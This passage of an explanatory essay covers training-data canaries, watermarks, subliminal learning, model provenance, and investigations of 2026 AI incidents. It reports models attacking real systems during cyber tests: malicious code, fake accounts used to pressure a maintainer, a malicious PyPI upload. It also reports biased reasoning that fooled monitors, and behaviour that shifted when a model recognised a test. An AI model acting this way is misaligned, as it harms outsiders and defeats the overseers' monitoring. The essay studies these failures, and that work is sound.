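Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, called such random strings canaries. They added one, "The random number is 281265017", to a small collection of financial news, trained a model on it, and computed the log-perplexity of the sentence with every possible nine-digit number. Log-perplexity is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. The canary had the lowest value, 14.63. The next lowest was 18.56, for a number that differed by one digit, so the model gave the canary about 15 times the probability of that sentence.

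A high probability alone would prove little, since any decent model finds "Mary had a little lamb" more likely than random words. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare a canary only with strings of the same format that they could have inserted but did not:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

If the owner of a page plants a string drawn from 2²⁰ (1,048,576) equally likely candidates, and that string ranks first, its exposure is 20 bits. The chance of that rank is 1 in 1,048,576 if the model never trained on the string. This holds even if the model assigns some strings much higher probability than others, because the draw did not depend on those probabilities. A rank of 1,024 gives an exposure of 10 bits, and the chance of ranking at least that high is about 0.1%. A rank in the middle gives an exposure of 1 bit, and *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023)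 gives this as the typical value when a model has memorised nothing.

The calculation no longer applies if the owner plants many canaries and reports the best one. With 1,000 canaries, the chance that at least one reaches an exposure of 10 by luck is about 62%. Small pools of candidates also limit how strong the evidence can be. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) ranks each of 20 canaries against 100 variants, so each canary has a 1 in 101 chance of ranking first by luck.

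Low exposure does not show that a string was absent from the training data. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised its canary after four insertions. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails, was trained on about a billion sequences, and 10,000 insertions raised its canary's exposure only to 10. Exposure depends only on rank, so this means that the canary was in the top thousandth of candidates, not that it was 1,000 times more likely than another phrase, as Carlini and colleagues describe it.

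### Copyright traps

Map-makers used to draw fictitious streets to catch anyone who copied their maps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea on books in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They used another model to generate random sequences, inserted each into a different book between 1 and 1,000 times, and added the books to the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They then compared CroissantLLM's loss on these traps with its loss on similar sequences left out of the training data.

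The AUC is the probability that a random trap from the training data scores as more familiar than a random sequence from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Traps of 100 tokens reached an AUC of 0.748 when repeated 1,000 times and 0.639 when repeated 100 times. Traps of 25 tokens reached only 0.557 with 1,000 repeats. Methods that look for the book's own text, without a trap, scored 0.51 and 0.52 on this model.

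An AUC of 0.748 is far weaker evidence than one chance in a million, so a single trap would not settle a court case. Few authors would accept 1,000 copies of a meaningless passage in a book, though a news site could spread the copies across many articles and hide them from human readers. Traps also fail if the developer's data cleaning removes repeated passages, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) studies traps whose copies differ slightly.

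The experiment is better evidence about memorisation in general than about any one book. Because Meeus and colleagues randomly chose the sequences and where to insert them, only the insertion can explain a systematic difference in loss. Studies of naturally repeated text lack this randomisation. In a large public text collection, the passages that recur most often also tend to be easier to predict, so a model's low loss on them may have little to do with repetition.

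### Watermarks in a model's output

A company can also mark everything its model writes. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to pick a random part of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens. The program then raises their logits slightly before the model chooses the next token. Anyone with the key can recompute the green lists for a text and count the matches. If half the vocabulary is green each time, an unmarked text of 100 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens, and the chance of 75 or more is less than one in three million.

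Raising logits changes the text a little. An alternative leaves the logits alone and uses the key and the last few tokens to compute the random numbers for sampling. Each token still has its original probability, but the key holder can recompute the numbers. For each token in the text, the detector adds −ln(1 − R) to the score, where R is that token's random number, between 0 and 1. The score averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text, because the sampling favors tokens with a high R.

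Neither method leaves much of a mark when the model is nearly certain of the next token, since the random numbers then rarely affect the choice. Google's SynthID-Text also leaves each token's probability unchanged, and a trial on about 20 million live Gemini responses found no significant loss of quality, according to *Watermarking* (2026). But it has the same weakness. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) measured detection on two models with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. The detector caught 39% of marked 200-token passages and 56–59% of 400-token ones. On computer code, detection was barely better than chance, and 25–31% of samples were identical with and without the watermark.

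A false-positive rate of 1% is high if marked texts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 short texts come from the marked model. At these rates, the detector would flag 39 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so most flagged texts would be false positives. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter threshold for Meta's watermark, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and detected 63.3% of marked answers across five languages. They also tested a million unmarked Wikipedia passages and found that false positives did not exceed the nominal rate.

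Some watermarks carry a message, such as a number identifying the model or the user. *XMark* (2026) warns that a decoder may produce a message even from unmarked text, so an investigator has to establish that the text is marked before trusting the message. Even a real mark shows only that somebody generated those words with the key. A person may have pasted them into their own document, or another model may have copied them from its prompt.

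### Watermarks that survive training

A model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the watermark. If the watermark chooses its green list from the previous two tokens, for example, the same two tokens always produce the same list. Certain continuations are therefore more common in the training text than in ordinary text, and the new model learns some of that preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on 14 million tokens of instructions and answers from Llama-2-chat-7B. When 5% of the text was marked, they detected the watermark with p below 10⁻⁵, meaning that a result at least this strong would have a probability below 1 in 100,000 if the model had not trained on marked text.

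This required access to the new model's next-token predictions, but not to its training texts. With only the model's written replies, detection required about 10% of the training text to be marked. Detection was also weaker when the test language differed from the language of the training text, because fewer token sequences overlapped.

They also found that this test can easily go wrong. To find the faint signal, they prompt the suspect model with marked text, and the model may repeat parts of it. When the test counted sequences already in the prompt, it gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had never trained on marked text. Excluding those sequences raised the average to 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

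Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, use a test that works like canary exposure. They score the model with the true key and with many random keys, up to a million in all, and divide the true key's rank by the number of keys to get a p-value. In training runs of 10 billion tokens, they inserted about half a million marked tokens (0.005%). After one insertion, they could not distinguish the marked models from unmarked ones. After 16 insertions, the signal was clear in models trained from scratch but weaker in a model that had already trained on other text.

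One of their two keys scored high even on some models that had trained only on unmarked text. The p-values were right on average over many keys, but a model's developer could still be wrongly accused if the data owner happened to use a key like this one. They suggest that owners first try out keys on models and data like those they expect to test. Results like this are also a reason for caution about extremely small p-values from formulas that assume independent scores. For example, TextSeal's developers trained a 3-billion-parameter student on reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter teacher and reported a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The watermark surely carried over to the student, but the exact exponent is not reliable.

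*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) describes a method for dataset owners who can see only a model's replies. Huang and colleagues secretly chose 250 random pairs of words and had GPT-5 edit a dataset so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. They then asked the suspect model for 20,000 exam questions and checked whether the chosen pairs appeared together unusually often compared with pairs they had not chosen. If 2% of all pairs met that threshold, about 5 of the 250 chosen pairs should meet it by chance, and the probability of 15 or more doing so would be about 1 in 5,000.

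At a false-positive rate of 5%, this method detected training in 58 of 60 runs, while two other methods with the same access detected it in 36 and 10. But these were fine-tuning runs that went through the marked data three times, so the result does not show that the method would work on data seen once among trillions of tokens.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then use the rest to fine-tune a student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than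 before, even though a search of the fine-tuning data for cats would find nothing.

Shared starting weights help to explain this. Suppose a small change Δ to the weights gives the teacher its trait. On any prompt, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If a student with the original weights takes a gradient step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we take the dot product with Δ:

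Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²

This is never negative, so the student doesn't move away from the trait, whatever the prompt is about. A student with different starting weights has different derivatives K, and Δ · ηKᵀJΔ can be positive or negative.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share an initialisation. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that transfer can occur without a shared initialisation but is much weaker. They trained many small Pythia students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and controls on numbers from models without one. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any control did, by a median of 35.3 percentage points over the matching control. When they came from models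 that differed in both initialisation and the order of their training data, 19% of students favoured the animal more than any control did, and the median gain among those students was only 0.8 points.

A capability can transfer in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student improved at counting letters by about 17 percentage points after training on a better Qwen teacher's answers to general instructions. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control.

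The effect also depends on how researchers train and test the student. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. The add-on's rank limits how complicated it can be. At the best rank, a Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training and 50.4% afterwards, but only 12.9% when tested without the system prompt used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they call it an artefact of LoRA. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia when training all the weights, so LoRA is not necessary in every model.

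In these experiments the trait itself serves as the mark. The students and controls differ only in whether their teacher had the trait, so comparing them shows that the teacher's trait caused the student's. Outside an experiment, it is harder to infer the teacher's trait from the student's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that similar traits transfer in clusters, so the trait noticed in a student may not be the one its teacher had.

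### Which model came from which

Training usually starts from random weights, which can serve as a mark even though nobody planted them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this mark to test whether two models started from separate random weights. Shuffling the neurons within a layer, for example, gives a network that was just as likely to arise. If model A resembles model B far more than it resembles shuffled versions of B, chance is a poor explanation for the resemblance. The test correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open models, and its p-values are exact under its assumptions about architecture and training. But it does not show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

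Comparing weights also fails to detect when one model, the student, has learned from the outputs of another, the teacher. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) classifies the two as unrelated because the student inherits no weights. A watermark inherited from the teacher would indicate that they are related. Both results could be correct, since a teacher can be a causal origin of a student's behaviour without being an origin of its weights.

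Outsiders can often see only a model's replies. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the random order in which the developer shuffled the training data. Models memorize texts seen later in training slightly better, so a developer who recorded the order can test whether a suspect model's memorization follows it.

Other methods compare the replies of two models and infer descent from similarity. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that independently developed models can also be similar, and that heavy modification can make a descendant unlike its parent. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared single-token replies and identified the right family for 59.5% of 163 models, against 18.4% by chance. *TokenPrint* (2026) ranked 33 candidate parents for each of five models. The true parent ranked first for one model and second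 for the other four, each time behind a relative from the same developer.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 100% accuracy in identifying the families of 76 modified models, using internal directions associated with refusal. But there were only six candidate families, and the true one was always among them. An investigator usually cannot be sure that the candidates include the true family. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more cautious method, which first tests whether any candidate is unusually close to the model and then returns a set of likely parents.

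### From a mark to an unmarked output

Suppose a newspaper's canary ranks first in a model, and the model also writes an unmarked sentence that appears in the same article. The canary's rank is strong evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in the training data. But it does not show that the article caused the sentence, because a text's presence in the training data is often neither necessary nor sufficient for a given output (Kirchenbauer et al., 2026).

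But if a model writes the mark itself, the planted text is a cause of that output. For example, a model would almost certainly not complete "The random number is" with the nine planted digits if it had not been trained on the planted text.

The same limit applies to marks that pass from one model to another. In TextSeal, a student model solved 64.5% of school mathematics problems before it trained on a teacher model's reasoning and 79.9% afterwards. The inherited watermark is evidence that the student trained on that reasoning, but it does not show which problems the student learned to solve and which it could already solve. Comparing the student's answers before and after training would help.

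A developer could support causal claims about unmarked outputs by randomising whole documents instead of strings, as in the datamodels experiment, but this would take as much retraining as that experiment did. A document owner who cannot retrain the model has to rely on influence estimates, and a mark then helps only by confirming that the document was in the training data.

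## Investigations of real incidents

When a model does something harmful outside an experiment, investigators usually have only the finished run to work from. The best-documented cases come from cybersecurity tests in 2026. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In another test, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the website that supplies most Python software.

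Both tests asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, and in both it wrote that its targets were part of the simulation. If that belief caused the attacks, the model had mainly made a factual mistake, and better information should have prevented them. Better information would not have helped if the belief was only an excuse.

### Checking the written reasoning

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on its written reasoning.

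One reason for the change was a comparison using the PyPI incident. Investigators showed each result of the model's commands to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly interpreted the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as simulated in 72% and did not address whether it was real in 27%.

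The earlier context therefore affected how the model read the evidence, but removing all of it at once doesn't show which part mattered. Some of the effect was reasonable, because the model had been told in the prompt that it had no internet access. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each independent piece of evidence was ten times as likely to appear on the real internet. A simulation would still be about ten times as likely after one piece of evidence, the odds would be about even after two, and the real internet would be about ten times as likely after three. The prompt might therefore explain why a reasonable model would misread the first few pieces of evidence, but it can't justify hundreds of misreadings.

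Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that possibility. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and later almost to zero. It rose again to about 40% after a compaction, in which software replaces a long history with a summary. When the question came as a private note that the operators would not read, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers instead of 13%. These experiments show what affects the model's answers but don't establish why it acted as it did.

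### Replaying a run with one fact changed

To study the actions, investigators cut the transcript just before a harmful step, edit it, and let the model continue many times. They compare these continuations with ones from the unedited transcript. In the longer replays, another model simulates the output of any commands, so nothing reaches the internet. The method intervenes on the prompt, most of which is by this point the model's own earlier work.

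Anthropic replayed the PyPI run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. When Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, such as certificate details, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. The share of continuations in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

A more explicit edit did work. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of continuations, however, it looked for a simulated way to do so. Perhaps the model was willing to upload the package as long as there was some chance that the target was simulated, and the other evidence left that possibility open.

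In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. This model wrote openly that the company's site was real. In replays of the unedited transcript, it accessed the company's systems 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a years-old business made almost no difference (67%). A banner prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A firmer message from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7's behaviour thus depended on whether it seemed to have permission rather than whether the company seemed real.

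The effect of an edit also depends on its position. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. It never stopped without the reminder. An edit that fails early in a transcript might therefore work if placed later.

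An internal research model at Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems and stopped after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when a fictitious name replaced the real one. The name seems to have been necessary for stopping, but far from sufficient. Anthropic then wrote the opening of the model's reasoning. The model always stopped after an opening that described the environment as real, never after one that described it as simulated, and 14% of the time after a neutral one. For this model, at least, a written statement about whether the environment is real can determine what it does next.

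### Telling the model that its target was a real person

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the UK incident from the moment the model was about to submit its malicious code. They gave it a compaction summary of the run so far, from which they had removed misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. They ran nine versions 25 times each, ranging from no additions to all 16.

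Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, where continuing includes attempting or preparing a harmful action. The true rate of continuing could still be as low as about 89%, so the additions may have had a small effect, but not a large one.

When the researchers asked the model directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, so it had not simply overlooked them. Adding a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 in 25. The summary could therefore change the model's behaviour as well as its answers, but the information that the maintainer was real changed only its answers.

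If Mythos 5 had attacked because the evidence suggested that the maintainer was simulated, adding strong evidence that the maintainer was real should have reduced the attacks. Its stated reason is therefore a poor explanation of its behaviour. But it sometimes still wrote that the maintainer was simulated after this evidence was added. It may not have needed that belief to attack, or it may have needed the belief but formed it regardless of the evidence. Distinguishing these possibilities would require controlling the written reasoning, as Anthropic did with the internal research model.

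The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one explicit line stopped the PyPI upload. The position of the edits may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the most recent result, while the UK additions were in a summary that came before up to 50 turns of work. The UK replay also began later in the attack and counted preparation as continuing it.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue its task. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, 90% of Mythos 5's answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, so lack of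 ability does not explain them.

All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems, because the conclusion was false, and arguments for false conclusions are more likely to be invalid. A better test would be a case where believing the target is simulated would hinder the task.

Other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But the size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

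An unreliable stated reason can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found they would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

### Finding the step that mattered

These replays start from points that the investigators chose. In a run of nearly 2,000 actions, like the one that led to the PyPI upload, it may not be obvious which step to examine. One could redraw each step in turn, rerun everything after it, and see how far the outcome moves. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how this can go wrong in a run with only four steps:

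1. The agent tosses a coin that nothing else uses.
2. It retrieves a value r, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. It tosses another unused coin.
4. It calls a tool whose result t equals r with probability 0.9 and is the opposite otherwise.

The outcome is

y = 0.5r + 0.5t

In the original run r and t were both 1, so y was 1. Suppose we redraw the first coin and rerun the later steps with fresh randomness. This reruns the retrieval too, so r, t and y each average 0.5. Subtracting the original outcome gives the coin an effect of −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval also gives −0.50, so the useless coin looks as important as the step that decided the outcome.

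Mahale's alternative reuses the original run's random draws in the later steps. Redrawing the first coin then leaves r and t at 1, so the coin's effect is 0. Redrawing the retrieval gives r = 0 half the time. The tool copies that value, so y again averages 0.5.

| Step | Effect with fresh draws | Effect with shared draws |
|---|---|---|
| First coin | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second coin | −0.05 | 0 |
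| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Anthropic and the UK institute used fresh randomness, but they largely avoided this error by comparing edited replays with unedited replays instead of with the original run. In the example, y averages 0.5 whether we keep the first coin or redraw it, so the coin's effect is 0. If we keep the retrieved value and rerun the rest, y averages 0.95. If we redraw the retrieval too, y averages 0.5, so redrawing it has an effect of −0.45. This comparison shows what tends to happen from a given point onwards. To find out what would have happened in the original run after an edit, we need that run's random draws.

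A step with an effect of zero may still have influenced the output, even with shared draws. In one run in ten, the tool reverses the retrieved value, so r and t add up to 1 and y is 0.5 whatever the agent retrieved. Redrawing the retrieval has no effect in these runs, but redrawing it while holding t fixed would change y by 0.25 on average.

Investigators can also disagree about which question to ask. Mahale compared the shared-draw method with an existing rule that picks the last step with a detectable effect. In 60 simulated runs, the rule always picked the tool call, while the shared-draw method found the largest effect at the retrieval in 52 of them. The tool call settled the outcome, and the retrieval supplied the value that made the difference, so an incident report should say which one it means by "the cause".

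Reusing random draws is harder with a real agent because an edit changes the text the model reads, and the same random number may then select an unrelated word. Mahale also notes that recording the random seed does not guarantee an exact replay, because results can depend on which other requests a server processes at the same time.

### Activations and steering

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5's activations contradicted its written reasoning. It used its activation-to-text tool and a second method, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words such as "probably" scored high on the template lens at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Of 234 actions in which the model's text referred to a simulation, 44 had an activation-to-text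 description suggesting that the environment was real.

These findings come from reading alone, and Anthropic considers them inconclusive. The tool can invent details, so the 44 cases would be stronger evidence if they were compared with the corresponding figure for runs that really were simulated. Anthropic also found descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" for 4% of the answers in which the model, asked follow-up questions, called its actions harmless. But the model was writing a justification in those answers, so the tool may only have been describing the text.

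Steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the activations while the model runs, can test whether such a representation affects behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case involving Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The 0% rate therefore depended on something the direction encodes, which may include more than test recognition, since a direction can affect several things at once.

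The same doubt applies to newer models. In 100 simulated scenarios similar to the UK incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the models had improved or had become better at recognising tests. Repeating the Sonnet experiment on Opus 5.5 would be one way to find out.

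### Searching for the cause in training

Replays and steering show what affects a trained model's behavior, but not how the model acquired that behavior. Retraining without the responsible data would be the strongest test, but investigators have to find that data first. Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but found no definitive root cause.

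It did find examples of such reasoning during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. But these examples did not become more common as training went on. This is evidence against Järviniemi and colleagues' hypothesis that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps to complete the task. The evidence is not conclusive, because an average over all tasks could hide an increase in a few of them.

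The closest Anthropic came to a retraining test was adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning, which reduced biased reasoning on a held-out evaluation. This shows that the added tasks help, but not that a lack of them caused the problem. Kowal and colleagues removed suspect examples and retrained, as described earlier, but they used small fine-tuned models and had chosen the flawed data themselves.

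### Complete explanation or practical questions

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the teams best placed to explain such incidents, had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and measures its progress by experiment. The team believes interpretability can be very useful without a nearly complete understanding of a model, and it cites the Sonnet 4.5 case as one of its main examples.

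Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the growing need to investigate incidents. Another is that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team has also found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Translating activations into text has been easier, but it is not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

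The incident investigations partly support this choice. Their firmest findings came from replays, which don't require knowing the model's internal mechanisms. But replays do not explain why "DO NOT ATTACK" usually stopped Mythos 5 when 16 indications that the maintainer was real did not. Without that explanation, investigators have to test each new situation separately. A better understanding of the mechanisms might also help investigators tell whether an activation description reveals a hidden doubt or merely paraphrases the text.

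Cammarata thinks the older aim has become more realistic. If neurons are as legible as he argues, researchers can study a network's circuits directly and use AI agents to run experiments on them at large scale. A commenter on the DeepMind post raises a strategic objection to short-term work, complaining that large parts of AI safety research no longer even aspire to solve misalignment. The commenter is mainly criticizing work other than pragmatic interpretability. The objection has some merit, because a field that only investigates failures as they occur may never learn enough to prevent them. But Cammarata's optimism rests mostly on descriptions of individual neurons, and explaining the PyPI incident would require tracing neurons' combined effects through a run of nearly 2,000 actions.
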